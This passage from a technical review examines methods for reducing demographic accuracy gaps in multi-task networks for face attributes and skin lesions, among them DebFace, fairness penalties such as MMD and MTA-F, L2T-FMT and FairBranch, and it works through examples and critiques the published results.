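An adversarial loss then removes the other attributes from each list. For example, the gender head receives the lists for age, ethnicity and identity, and training adjusts the shared layers until its gender predictions from those lists are no better than chance. Gender information can still remain in the gender list, where the gender head needs it.

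DebFace has a second loss to reduce statistical links between the lists that the heads might not detect. An extra classifier receives either four lists from the same face or four lists from different faces, and learns to tell the two cases apart. If the age list still contained information about gender, it would sometimes contradict a gender list from another face, and the classifier could detect the mixture. The shared layers learn to make the two cases indistinguishable.

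Gong and colleagues compared DebFace with single-task networks that had the same design as its shared layers and were trained on the same photographs. For each task, they measured the standard deviation of accuracy across demographic groups.

| Task | Standard deviation, single-task | Standard deviation, DebFace |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 12.38 | 10.22 |
| Age | 10.83 | 7.61 |
| Ethnicity | 14.58 | 10.00 |

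With DebFace, the standard deviation across groups fell by 17 per cent for gender and by about 30 per cent for age and ethnicity. This is better evidence for multi-task networks than most, because it compares a network that predicts all three attributes with a single-task baseline. But the comparison did not include an ordinary multi-task network, so it cannot separate the effect of sharing a network between tasks from the effect of splitting the features. The standard deviation also falls when accuracy drops for the best-served groups. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that, in face recognition, groups with many photographs lost accuracy while groups with few gained.

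Gong and colleagues also point out a general weakness of removal, which is that the head guiding it can be biased. If an ethnicity head is less reliable for women than for men, it will detect fewer traces of ethnicity in women's faces, and the shared layers will remove less. Training all the heads to correct one another is meant to reduce this problem but may not eliminate it, because the main training photographs had no demographic labels and the researchers used three other classifiers to supply them.

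Two further methods leave the protected attribute in the shared features and block it only on the way to the main head. *Attribute Aware Filter-Drop for Bias Invariant Classification* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2020) trains a multi-task network to find the features that predict the protected attribute, then drops those features for the main task. The abstract reports similar performance across ethnicities on the face datasets UTKFace and FairFace, even after training on highly skewed data, but gives no figures. Majumdar and colleagues' attention-aware debiasing weakens features instead of dropping them. Two small modules give each feature a weight between 0 and 1, one for its importance to the main task ($o_m$) and one for its importance to the protected attribute ($o_s$). The demographic head receives the feature multiplied by $o_s$, and the main head receives it multiplied by $o_m(1-o_s)$.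 For example, a feature with value 2 and $o_m = 0.9$ reaches the main head as 1.62 if $o_s = 0.1$, but as 0.36 if $o_s = 0.8$.

Attention-aware debiasing improved gender accuracy and narrowed the gaps in all four comparisons described earlier. On UTKFace, the gap between White and Asian faces fell from 5.5 points to 2.75, and accuracy rose for both women and men in each group. An older method in the same test reached a smaller gap, 2.0 points, but almost entirely by reducing accuracy for Asian faces, the higher-scoring group, from 87.0 to 83.9 per cent. It raised accuracy for White faces by less than half a point.

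The age results on UTKFace show that a narrower gap on one protected attribute can hide a wider gap on another. The accuracy gap between young and old faces fell slightly, from 3.75 to 3.38 points. But among old faces, accuracy rose from 88.25 to 92.5 per cent for women and fell from 84.0 to 82.5 per cent for men, so the gap between women and men more than doubled, from 4.25 to 10 points.

Majumdar and colleagues also tested their method without the module and head for the protected attribute. Accuracy hardly changed, but on UTKFace the gap between young and old faces was more than twice as wide as with the full method. The demographic head therefore seems to help when the method uses its output to choose which features to suppress, although a plain demographic head did not help in the same study.

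None of these methods solves the problem when the task and the protected attribute are the same. A classifier may recognise White faces as White more reliably than Indian faces as Indian, but removing ethnicity information would take away the features its ethnicity head needs. DebFace can make ethnicity predictions more even across genders and ages, but it cannot remove ethnicity information from the features the ethnicity head uses.

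### When the task needs what removal takes away

A more general objection is that removal discards useful features along with the shortcut. If the features contain no information about gender, neither does any prediction made from them. Complete removal therefore enforces demographic parity, even when the attribute really is more common in one group.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of women and men, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men are smiling. Guessing "woman" for every smiling face and "man" for every other face is then correct 60 per cent of the time. Features that support a perfect smile classifier always allow this guess, so the gender head's accuracy cannot fall to 50 per cent unless the smile head gets worse. The conflict between removing gender information and predicting the attribute is nearly total for CelebA's "5 o'clock shadow" label, which applies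 almost only to men.

A developer can avoid this conflict by removing gender information separately among faces labeled smiling and faces labeled not smiling. The gender head is then trained to distinguish women from men within each group. Even a perfect smile classifier doesn't help with this, so the shared layers can keep all the information they need to classify smiles. Removing gender completely in this way leads to equalized odds instead of demographic parity. However, the method requires enough photographs of every combination of gender and smile label, and a heavily skewed training set may have none of some combinations.

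DebFace shows that removing demographic information can reduce accuracy in practice. Its features for recognising identity had lost much but not all of this information. A new classifier could still predict gender from them with 73 per cent accuracy, down from 95 per cent for an ordinary face recognition network. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, accuracy fell from 99.38 to 98.97 per cent, which is about two-thirds more errors. More of the false matches were between people from different demographic groups, as one would expect, because gender and ethnicity help to tell people apart.

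Gong and colleagues put the information back with a small additional network that combines the identity features with the gender and ethnicity features. This version reached 99.50 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the ordinary network, but it also restores the information whose removal was supposed to reduce bias. Gong and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and bias that depends on the application.

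Other researchers have tried less aggressive ways to remove demographic information, or have stopped removing it. *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* (2022) identifies the features that the demographic head relies on most and reduces their influence on the main task. The paper reports better accuracy than adversarial methods with no more bias. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) compared many techniques and found shortcomings in adversarial training. The best results came from a method that uses group information by giving the network separate outputs for each group. The findings also held on CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute.

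### Both uses compared with single-task training

*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) compared both uses of a demographic head with a single-task network, but on medical images instead of faces. All three versions of the network were trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The single-task version had no demographic head, the second also predicted the patient's sex or age, with equal task weights, and the third used adversarial training to remove that information.

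For the experiments with sex as the protected attribute, they built seven training sets, with 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100 per cent women. Each had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and the test set was balanced. They trained every version five times on each set, for 105 runs in total. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

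Overall AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85 for all three versions, and none was clearly best. When men made up at least three quarters of the training set, all three did better on men, so neither demographic head removed the gap where a remedy was most needed.

According to the abstract, both heads narrowed or eliminated gaps in balanced and mostly female training sets. But the single-task network already did about equally well on women and men in those sets, and in the set with 75 per cent women, the adversarial network did worse on women than on men. The single-task network had a clear gap in favour of women only when the training set contained no men. Both networks with a demographic head did equally well on women and men when trained on that set. A sex head cannot learn anything about the difference between women and men from images of women alone, so the improvement must have another cause,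 possibly chance.

Raumanns and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures, based on how well the ordinary sex head predicted sex. Its AUC was 0.73 when the training data had equal numbers of women and men, but fell to 0.64 when only 5 per cent were women. In the second case, the head gave nearly every patient a very high probability of being a man. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, was 0.001 for men and 0.959 for women, where 1 is the worst possible. A head that has barely learned to recognise women gives the shared layers little useful information about them. Raumanns and colleagues did not examine the adversarial head in this way, but it would also have few examples of women to learn from.

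When age was the protected attribute, the patients in the training sets were mostly young, mostly old or balanced between the two. All versions of the model did best on patients aged 50 or under and generally worse on older ones, whichever set they were trained on. Adding a demographic head did not remove this pattern. The age head was not very accurate, with an average error of 13.4 years even after balanced training. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes in older skin make lesions harder to judge. If so, the difference is in the images, and no treatment of the age information could correct it.

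The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the multi-task networks, because Raumanns and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best for the single-task version and used them for all three. They also wrote the adversarial version in different software. With only five runs per mix, they did not test whether differences were statistically significant.

Results might differ for faces, which reveal gender far more clearly than close-ups of skin lesions do. A gender head would have a stronger signal to learn from, and adversarial training would have more gender information to remove. But the head would still be less reliable for a group with too few examples.

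### Reducing gaps without protected labels

All the methods so far require labels for the protected attribute for at least some people in the training photographs. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using other attributes as stand-ins, for example when the task is to detect a big nose and nobody has recorded gender or age.

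1. Train an ordinary classifier for "Big Nose" and measure its accuracy separately for people with and without each of the other attributes, such as bangs or glasses.
2. Choose the attribute with the largest accuracy gap as a stand-in. A second one can be added if it also has a large gap and is statistically independent of the first.
3. Combine the labels into classes, such as "big nose with bangs" and "big nose without bangs". One stand-in gives four classes and two give eight.
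4. Train the features so that faces from the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. A further loss discourages the network's filters from duplicating one another.
5. Add a head that predicts "Big Nose" from these features.

A stand-in correlated with gender is meant to make the network learn the task properly for both women and men. This is closer to using group information than to removing it, because the features must distinguish the classes. Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues also trained a version with the true protected labels instead of stand-ins. The table gives accuracy for women and men on CelebA and on LFWA, a smaller dataset with the same 40 attributes.

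| Accuracy, women / men (%) | Ordinary network | One stand-in | True gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Nose, LFWA | 75.2 / 77.9 | 81.9 / 83.0 | 82.5 / 83.2 |
| 5 o'clock Shadow, LFWA | 93.9 / 66.8 | 93.9 / 70.8 | 93.9 / 71.1 |
| Wearing Necktie, CelebA | 99.9 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 90.7 | 99.9 / 91.3 |
| Gray Hair, CelebA | 99.1 / 93.2 | 99.3 / 95.9 | 99.3 / 96.0 |

The gaps narrowed because the worse-served group improved, without levelling down, and the stand-ins worked almost as well as the true labels. The average accuracy gap across groups defined by both gender and age also fell, from 8.6 to 6.4 points on LFWA and from 8.4 to 7.1 on CelebA. (The paper reports these gaps with a new measure, "overall performance equality", but its formula simplifies to the ordinary accuracy gap.)

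However, the ordinary networks were a weak baseline. On LFWA's "Bangs" label, the ordinary network predicted "no" for all 6,880 test faces. It probably did the same for neckties and grey hair on CelebA, since its accuracies for every group exactly match those of another method in the same comparison. A classifier that never detects a necktie is wrong about every man who wears one but still right about almost all women. The 18-point gap on neckties would then reflect how many more men than women wear them, and any network that had learned to recognise neckties would narrow it.

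The results for grey hair also cast doubt on the explanation. The stand-in's correlation with gender was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the gender gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, almost as far as with the true gender labels. The stand-in therefore cannot have worked mainly as a substitute for gender here. The choice of attribute seems to matter, since randomly chosen ones left larger gaps, but the chosen attributes may have helped mostly by teaching the network to detect grey hair at all.

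## Adding a fairness penalty to every task

Adding or removing demographic information affects the gap between groups only indirectly. A developer can also measure the gap during training and add it to the loss as a fairness penalty, so that training aims to reduce both the errors and the gap. In a multi-task network, each task has its own gap, and all the penalties act on the shared layers.

### One penalty and one more weight per task

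The plain method treats each task as if it were alone. Wang and colleagues write the total loss as

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\left[L_t(\theta_{sh},\theta_t)+\lambda_t F_t(\theta_{sh},\theta_t)\right]$$

where $L_t$ is the usual loss for wrong answers on task $t$ (the accuracy loss), $F_t$ is the fairness penalty, and $\lambda_t$ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the task is smiling, the protected attribute is gender, the accuracy loss is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.10. A change to the network would raise the accuracy loss to 0.32 and halve the penalty to 0.05. If $\lambda_t$ is 1, the sum falls from 0.40 to 0.37, so training moves in that direction. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.2, the sum rises from 0.32 to 0.33, and training moves away from it.

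The penalty pushes the two groups' scores in opposite directions. Task weights alone cannot do this, because they multiply both groups' losses by the same number. Like the accuracy losses, each task's penalty affects only that task's head and the shared layers.

Adding a fairness penalty to every task doubles the number of weights to set from $T$ to $2T$, which is 80 for the 40 attributes of CelebA. Even with two tasks whose task weights add up to 1, three weights remain free, and trying ten values of each takes 1,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 runs to tune each of their methods, with $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 5. This was feasible because their networks had a single shared layer of 32 or 64 units, but few developers could do the same with a deep network for faces.

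A weight that works early in training may also be wrong later. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found this with another kind of penalty, which requires similar cases to get similar predictions. At a fixed weight, the penalty could stop having any effect or outweigh the tasks, so they adjust the weight during training according to how often the predictions break this requirement.

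### Three ways to compute the penalty

Wang and colleagues want equal false positive rates, so they compute their penalties only on negative examples, which for smiling are the unsmiling faces. A penalty for true positive rates would use the smiling faces instead, and one for equalized odds would be the sum of the two penalties.

The first of their three penalties is a correlation. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, were working on a Google system that acts against items breaking a product policy. It wrongly flagged items from one group of users 5.3 times as often as items from everyone else. Few users had disclosed their demographics, so the system could not set a separate threshold for each group. Adversarial training helped but was sometimes unstable. They therefore added the absolute correlation between the network's score $f(x)$ and group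 membership $G$ among negative examples:

$$F_{\text{corr}}=\left|\text{Corr}\big(f(x),G\,\big|\,Y=0\big)\right|$$

This needs group labels for only some of the training examples, and none once the system is in use.

With two groups, the correlation is zero as soon as their average scores are equal, even if one group's scores are far more spread out. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced it with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole distributions. It uses a similarity function, for example $k(a,b)=\exp(-(a-b)^2/l^2)$, which is 1 for two equal scores and close to 0 for scores much further apart than $l$. With $a_i$ for the $m$ scores in group A and $b_j$ for the $n$ scores in group B,

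$$F_{\text{MMD}}=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(a_i,a_{i'})+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(b_j,b_{j'})-\frac2{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the two sets of scores match, the terms sum to zero.

The third penalty is the false positive gap itself. Wang and colleagues write it as a count of mislabelled examples, but a count gives no gradient for training because it does not change when a score moves from 0.62 to 0.61. Hu and colleagues instead average the scores, so an unsmiling face with a score of 0.62 contributes 0.62 of a false positive.

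The table applies the penalties to two unsmiling women and two unsmiling men, with $l=0.1$ as in Prost and colleagues' experiments.

| Smiling scores, women / men | Gap in counted false positives | Gap in average score | Correlation | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 / 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.7, 0.1 / 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.06, 0.03 / 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

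In the second row, the network wrongly labels one of the two women, but neither man, as smiling, and only MMD shows a difference. In the third row, every answer is right and all the scores are close to zero, yet the correlation is as high as in the first row because it divides the difference between the groups by the overall spread of the scores. A correlation penalty can therefore keep affecting training after the network has stopped making errors.

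Prost and colleagues compared correlation and MMD penalties on the income task from the UCI-Adult census records, with gender as the protected attribute. As they raised the weight of the correlation penalty, the false positive gap fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85 to 65 per cent. A program that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everybody would do better on both measures, with no gap and about 75 per cent accuracy, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset earned $50,000 or less. With MMD, the gap fell below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83 per cent. At small weights, the two penalties did about equally well.

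*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy a fairness penalty loses on a single face task. It penalises distance covariance, a relative of correlation that also detects links correlation misses. When features were trained on CelebA with this penalty and a new head was fitted without it, accuracy on "Young" was 79.1 per cent with gender as the protected attribute and 84.0 per cent with pale skin, against 85.0 per cent for ordinary training. One penalty could cover gender, black hair and pale skin together, but most of the fairness gaps then narrowed less than when each attribute had its own penalty.

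Training estimates the penalty from a small batch of examples at a time, whichever formula is used. Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 for their smallest dataset. If a batch contains 20 negative examples from each group, and the true false positive rate is 10 per cent in both, the measured rates will still differ by 7 or 8 percentage points on average. The penalty therefore partly corrects for noise, and this affects small groups most.

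### Dividing the penalty between heads and shared layers

The plain method applies the same penalty to a task's head and to the shared layers. Wang and colleagues considered this a poor use of the network's capacity and proposed multi-task-aware fairness (MTA-F), which divides the penalty according to the labels for the other tasks. Each head is meant to address unfairness specific to its own task, while the shared layers address unfairness common to several tasks.

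Suppose a network detects smiles and glasses, and gender is the protected attribute. An unsmiling face with glasses is a negative example for smiling only, so it can matter for the false positive gap on smiling but not for the one on glasses. MTA-F uses only such faces for the penalty on the smiling head:

$$F_t^{\text{head}}=F(\text{negative on } t \text{ only}),\qquad F_t^{\text{shared}}=F(\text{all negatives on } t)-F_t^{\text{head}}$$

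Here is a batch of eight faces.

| Face | Smiling | Glasses | Smiling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Woman 2 | No | No | 0.6 |
| Woman 3 | No | No | 0.6 |
| Woman 4 | Yes | No | 0.9 |
| Man 1 | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Man 2 | No | No | 0.3 |
| Man 3 | No | No | 0.1 |
| Man 4 | Yes | No | 0.8 |

With the gap in average scores as the penalty, the smiling task works out as follows.

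1. The six unsmiling faces average 0.5 for women and 0.2 for men. The difference, 0.3, is the penalty in the plain method.
2. Only woman 1 and man 1 are unsmiling and wear glasses. Their scores differ by 0.1, and this penalty goes to the smiling head.
3. The remainder, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, goes to the shared layers.

For the glasses task, only woman 4 and man 4, who smile and wear no glasses, count for the head. The accuracy losses still train the whole network.

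The gap among the unsmiling faces without glasses is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, not the remainder of 0.2. Wang and colleagues point out that the two differ but do not discuss a side effect of the subtraction. Woman 1 counts for a third of the women's average in step 1 and for all of it in step 2, so she counts for minus two thirds in the remainder. The shared layers can therefore lower their penalty by raising her smiling score, although she isn't smiling, and by lowering man 1's. This works against the smiling head, which is supposed to bring these two scores together. The same thing happens with this penalty whenever both gaps run in the same direction. The accuracy loss still pushes both faces' scores down, so the practical effect may be small.

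MTA-F also adds a third weight for each task, the ratio between the penalties on the head and on the shared layers. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning runs so that the extra weight would not give MTA-F an unfair advantage.

They tested it on census, credit and law school records, using a different penalty each time. Each dataset had two tasks, with gender as the protected attribute. None of these experiments involved faces. The table gives the average false positive gap and the average error, both relative to ordinary single-task networks.

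| Relative gap / relative error | No penalty | Plain penalty | MTA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult (MMD) | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.09 / 1.10 | 0.04 / 1.08 |
| German credit records (false positive gap) | 0.13 / 0.84 | 0.10 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 0.83 |
| US law students (correlation) | 0.35 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.97 |

MTA-F has the smallest gap and the lowest error on every dataset. On the census and law school records, though, the plain penalty alone achieves most of the absolute reduction in the gap. For income in the census data, the gap was 7.2 percentage points without a penalty, 1.9 with the plain penalty and 0.8 with MTA-F.

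The advantage of MTA-F over the plain penalty is also uncertain, because each figure comes from a single run chosen using test results. In the small German test set, one extra false positive would change a group's rate by more than half a percentage point, which is larger than the difference between the two methods' gaps on the credit task.

The results for the other German task, classifying loans as good or bad, are inconsistent. In the paper's task-by-task results, the gap under the plain penalty is 0.0879, almost six times the gap without a penalty. If that were right, the relative gap for the German records would be roughly 0.6 instead of 0.10. Either 0.0879 is a misprint or the plain penalty failed badly on this dataset.

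Hu and colleagues trained a network on 29 CelebA face attributes with a limit on the average gap over all tasks, for comparison with their own method. With gender as the protected attribute, the equalized odds violation fell from 22.5 to 17.8 per cent, but accuracy fell from 87.7 to 74.6 per cent. With age, the violation fell from 11.4 to 7.7 per cent and accuracy from 87.7 to 76.9 per cent. A version tuned as carefully as Wang and colleagues' might have lost less accuracy. Still, these losses are much larger than in the census results, where the penalty barely reduced accuracy.

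### A second network that chooses the loss

Roy and Ntoutsi wanted to eliminate the penalty weights because the computation needed to search for them grows rapidly with each added task, and the best balance may change during training. In their method, Learning to Teach Fair Multi-tasking (L2T-FMT), each task trains for either accuracy or fairness at any given step, rather than for a weighted sum of the two. This leaves only the $T$ task weights, which GradNorm sets automatically.

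A second network, the teacher, makes the choice. The multi-task network is the student. They train together in a loop:

1. For each task, the teacher takes the current weights of the student's head and estimates the long-run value of training on the accuracy loss and of training on the fairness loss. It picks the higher.
2. The student computes the chosen loss for every task and updates its heads. GradNorm then adjusts the task weights, and the student updates its shared layers.
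3. The program measures the student's accuracy and equalized odds violation on each task and turns them into a reward.
4. The teacher adjusts its estimates to fit the rewards.

The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, meaning from rewards for its choices instead of from correct answers. With $\text{Acc}$ for accuracy and $\text{EO}$ for the violation, the reward on a task is

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}-\text{Acc}^{\text{best}}}{\text{Acc}^{\text{best}}},\ \frac{\text{EO}^{\text{best}}-\text{EO}}{1-\text{EO}^{\text{best}}}\right)$$

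where "best" marks the best value so far. Suppose the best accuracy is 0.90 and the smallest violation is 0.20. If the next step gives 0.909 and 0.16, the two fractions are 0.01 and 0.05, and the reward is 0.01. If accuracy rises to 0.909 but the violation grows to 0.24, the reward is −0.05. Taking the minimum means that a gain in one cannot pay for a loss in the other.

The standard is strict because the two records may come from different stages of training. A network that was most accurate in epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and fairest in epoch 15 must later beat both records at once to earn a positive reward. Late in training most rewards are probably negative, and the teacher is then choosing the less negative one.

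The fairness loss is not a penalty on the gap. It is the loss of the worse-served group, taken separately for faces with and without the attribute:

$$F_t=\max(\ell_{+,A},\,\ell_{+,B})+\max(\ell_{-,A},\,\ell_{-,B})$$

Here $\ell_{+,A}$ is the accuracy loss on group A's positive examples, $\ell_{-,A}$ is the loss on its negative examples, and likewise for B. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for smiling women, 0.5 for smiling men, 0.4 for unsmiling women and 0.2 for unsmiling men. The fairness loss is then 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the step trains only on smiling men and unsmiling women. Making results worse for the better-served group would not lower this loss, although that group can still lose accuracy as a side effect.

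Switching is possible because the worst-group loss still trains the network to give the right answers. Steps that used only a gap penalty could erase what the network had learned, because a network that gave every face the same score would have no gap.

As printed, the formula adds up the losses within each group instead of averaging them. A group with nine times as many faces could then count as worse served even if the network did better on each of its faces. The method works as described only if the losses are averaged.

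Roy and Ntoutsi also tested a version without a teacher, which always trains on whichever of the two losses is larger. They present this as a greedy way of choosing between the losses. If the losses are averages, this version would train on fairness at every step, because the accuracy loss can never exceed the fairness loss. The accuracy loss is a weighted average of the four losses in the example, or 0.35 if the four sets of faces are equally large, while the fairness loss is the sum of the two maxima. This makes the greedy version a useful comparison, because it shows what happens when the model is never trained on the accuracy loss.

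On census data, the teacher chose accuracy and fairness almost equally often. On CelebA with age groups, it clearly favoured accuracy on 13 of the 31 tasks, fairness on eight and neither on the other ten. Roy and Ntoutsi take the good results as a sign that the teacher chose well. They did not compare it with choosing at random, which would have produced much the same mix on the census data.

### Shared networks against separate fair ones

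Roy and Ntoutsi ran three comparisons. One used US census records with five tasks and gender as the protected attribute, with training on data from 2018 and testing on data from 2019. The other two used CelebA, once with gender as the protected attribute and 17 tasks, and once with age and 31 tasks. (The paper's text sometimes calls the age version "CelebA-Race", but CelebA has no labels for race.)

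The baseline is a set of separate networks, one for each task, trained for fairness as well as accuracy. The table gives each shared network's average accuracy and average equalized odds violation relative to that baseline. A relative accuracy above 1 and a relative violation below 1 would favour sharing.

| Relative accuracy / relative gap | No penalty | MTA-F | Always the larger loss | L2T-FMT |
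|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 5 tasks | 1.06 / 2.38 | 0.97 / 3.52 | 1.01 / 1.50 | 1.03 / 1.21 |
| CelebA, gender groups, 17 tasks | 0.89 / 2.72 | 0.95 / 2.29 | 0.86 / 1.77 | 0.97 / 1.51 |
| CelebA, age groups, 31 tasks | 0.94 / 2.61 | 0.85 / 1.79 | 0.86 / 1.72 | 0.95 / 1.52 |

L2T-FMT has the smallest relative gap each time, 12 to 19 per cent below the next best method, which is always the version that trains on the larger loss. On faces, L2T-FMT also has the highest accuracy. The larger-loss version's relative accuracy there is about 0.1 lower, as expected if it never trains for accuracy. The steps that the teacher assigned to accuracy do not seem to have reduced fairness.

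MTA-F does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. On the census data, its relative gap is larger than with no penalty. Tuning may be part of the reason. This network trained on data from more than a million people, so a search of 50,000 runs would have taken far more computation than on Wang and colleagues' small datasets.

With many tasks, MTA-F also runs out of the examples it needs. In the 17-task network, a face would count toward the smiling head's fairness penalty only if it were unsmiling and had all 16 other attributes. Even if each of these applied independently to half of all faces, fewer than three of the 162,770 training images would have all 16. Roy and Ntoutsi give this problem as their reason for not using such examples in their own method. When there are no such examples, the entire fairness penalty applies to the shared layers and none to the heads.

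Oddly, with gender groups on CelebA, the network without a penalty, trained for accuracy alone, was less accurate than MTA-F (0.89 against 0.95 in the table). Roy and Ntoutsi read this as support for mixing the aims of accuracy and fairness. But they used GradNorm to set the task weights for the network without a penalty and a search to tune them for MTA-F, so the difference in accuracy may come from the weights.

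The paper mostly compares L2T-FMT with the other shared networks. It discusses the baseline of separate networks less, though a developer deciding whether to share a network at all needs that comparison. Every relative gap in the table is above 1, so by this average every shared network, including those designed to be fair, was less fair than separate networks trained for fairness. On CelebA every relative accuracy is also below 1, so the separate networks were both fairer and more accurate. On the census data, all the shared networks except MTA-F were more accurate than the separate ones. On faces, sharing saved computation, because one network replaced 17 or 31.

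The average ratio may misstate the size of the disadvantage, because tasks with a tiny baseline gap can dominate the average. That seems to have happened here. In *FairBranch*, Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) reran L2T-FMT on the same two CelebA set-ups and reported differences from single-task networks instead of ratios. The average equalized odds violation was 0.1 percentage points larger than the baseline with gender groups and 0.3 points larger with age groups. The average gap in true positive rates alone was 0.2 points smaller with gender groups and the same with age groups. Accuracy was about 2 points lower in both set-ups.

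*FairBranch* does not state whether its single-task networks were trained for fairness, so the two papers may be using different baselines. If those networks were trained for fairness, sharing a network under L2T-FMT lowered accuracy by about 2 points and barely reduced fairness on average. If they were not, L2T-FMT made the shared network only about as fair as single-task networks with no fairness training.

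## When tasks conflict and output layers bring bias back

A fairness penalty on one task changes features that the other tasks also use, so it can make those tasks less fair. Suppose a network predicts "Smiling" and "Young", gender is the protected attribute, and one shared feature responds to makeup. The feature leads the network to label some women as smiling when they aren't, but it also helps the network recognise young women, whom it would otherwise miss more often than young men. A fairness penalty on "Smiling" that weakened this feature would narrow the gender gap on that task but widen it on "Young".

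The output heads can also create bias. Even if training removes nearly every difference between groups from the shared features, a head can turn the small difference that remains into a large one in its predictions.

### Fairness gradients that pull apart

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the shared layers have only two weights. The gradient of the fairness loss is (3, 1) for "Smiling" and (−2, 1) for "Young". Training moves weights against the gradient, so "Smiling" needs a lower first weight and "Young" a higher one. The dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. When it is negative, a small step against one gradient raises the other loss. The table shows the approximate changes for a step of 0.01 times the gradient. (The last row uses a correction explained below.)

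| Gradient used for the step | Fairness loss, "Smiling" | Fairness loss, "Young" |
|---|---|---|
| "Smiling" only | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| "Young" only | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Sum of both | −0.05 | 0 |
| Sum of both after correction | −0.05 | −0.025 |

If training simply adds the gradients, "Smiling" makes half the progress it would make alone and "Young" makes none. Roy and colleagues call it "bias transfer" when a multi-task network has a larger gap on a task than a single-task network, and they attribute it to such conflicts. Older methods correct similar conflicts between accuracy gradients, but on census data, Roy and colleagues found that fairness gradients still conflicted under two methods that deal only with accuracy.

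### Branching the network

The FairBranch method splits the upper shared layers into branches for related tasks and corrects fairness conflicts inside each branch.

1. Training starts with fully shared layers and one head per task. In each round, the program computes two gradients for every task, one for accuracy and one for fairness. The fairness loss is the worst-group loss also used in L2T-FMT.
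2. If a task's own two gradients conflict, its fairness gradient gets a weight of zero.
3. The program compares the heads' weights on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. It pairs the most similar tasks, provided they reach a threshold, which was 0.8 for faces.
4. Each pair gets its own copy of the top shared layer, and so does each task without a partner.
5. Later in training, the program compares these copies, pairs the groups again and splits the next layer down. It continues towards the input for as long as more than one group remains.
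6. Within each branch, it corrects fairness gradients that conflict before updating the weights.

The correction removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

In the example, $g_1\cdot g_2$ is −5 and $\lVert g_2\rVert^2$ is 5, so the "Smiling" gradient becomes (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2). Its dot product with the "Young" gradient is zero. Correcting the "Young" gradient against the original "Smiling" gradient gives (−0.5, 1.5). The two corrected gradients add up to (0.5, 3.5), and a small step against this sum lowers both losses.

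Roy and colleagues correct only the branched layers because the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of tasks. With two losses per task, $T$ tasks have $T(2T-1)$ pairs of gradients at every shared layer, or 561 for 17 tasks and 1,891 for 31. In a layer that all tasks share, resolving a conflict between two fairness gradients might create one with another task's accuracy gradient.

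The method loses some of the savings from sharing layers because tasks join in pairs, so a network with 17 tasks needs at least nine copies of its top shared layer. Step 2 also puts accuracy before fairness, since the fairness loss has no effect on a task whenever the two goals conflict.

Grouping heads by similar weights is also not fully justified. Roy and colleagues argue that all heads start from the same values, so heads that end up similar must have followed similar gradients. But their similarity scale gives the top score of 1 even to heads with exactly opposite weights, so a high score does not guarantee that the gradients agree.

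The FairBranch experiments used the same CelebA tasks as L2T-FMT, 17 with gender as the protected attribute and 31 with age. The table gives the average difference from single-task networks in percentage points. PCGrad and Recon reduce only conflicts between accuracy gradients.

| Difference from single-task | Accuracy, gender groups | Equalized odds violation, gender | Accuracy, age groups | Equalized odds violation, age |
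|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | +3.5 | +0.8 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Recon | +2.6 | +0.1 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| L2T-FMT | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| FairBranch | +3.6 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

FairBranch has the smallest violation in both tests and is more accurate than the single-task networks, but the fairness differences are tiny. Its violation is 0.3 points below that of the single-task networks for gender and the same for age. With age groups, it also gains much less accuracy than PCGrad or Recon. The single-task networks may have had no fairness training, so these figures cannot show how FairBranch compares with separate networks trained to be fair. Its clearest advantage is over L2T-FMT. With gender groups, FairBranch is almost 6 points more accurate than L2T-FMT and has a slightly smaller violation.

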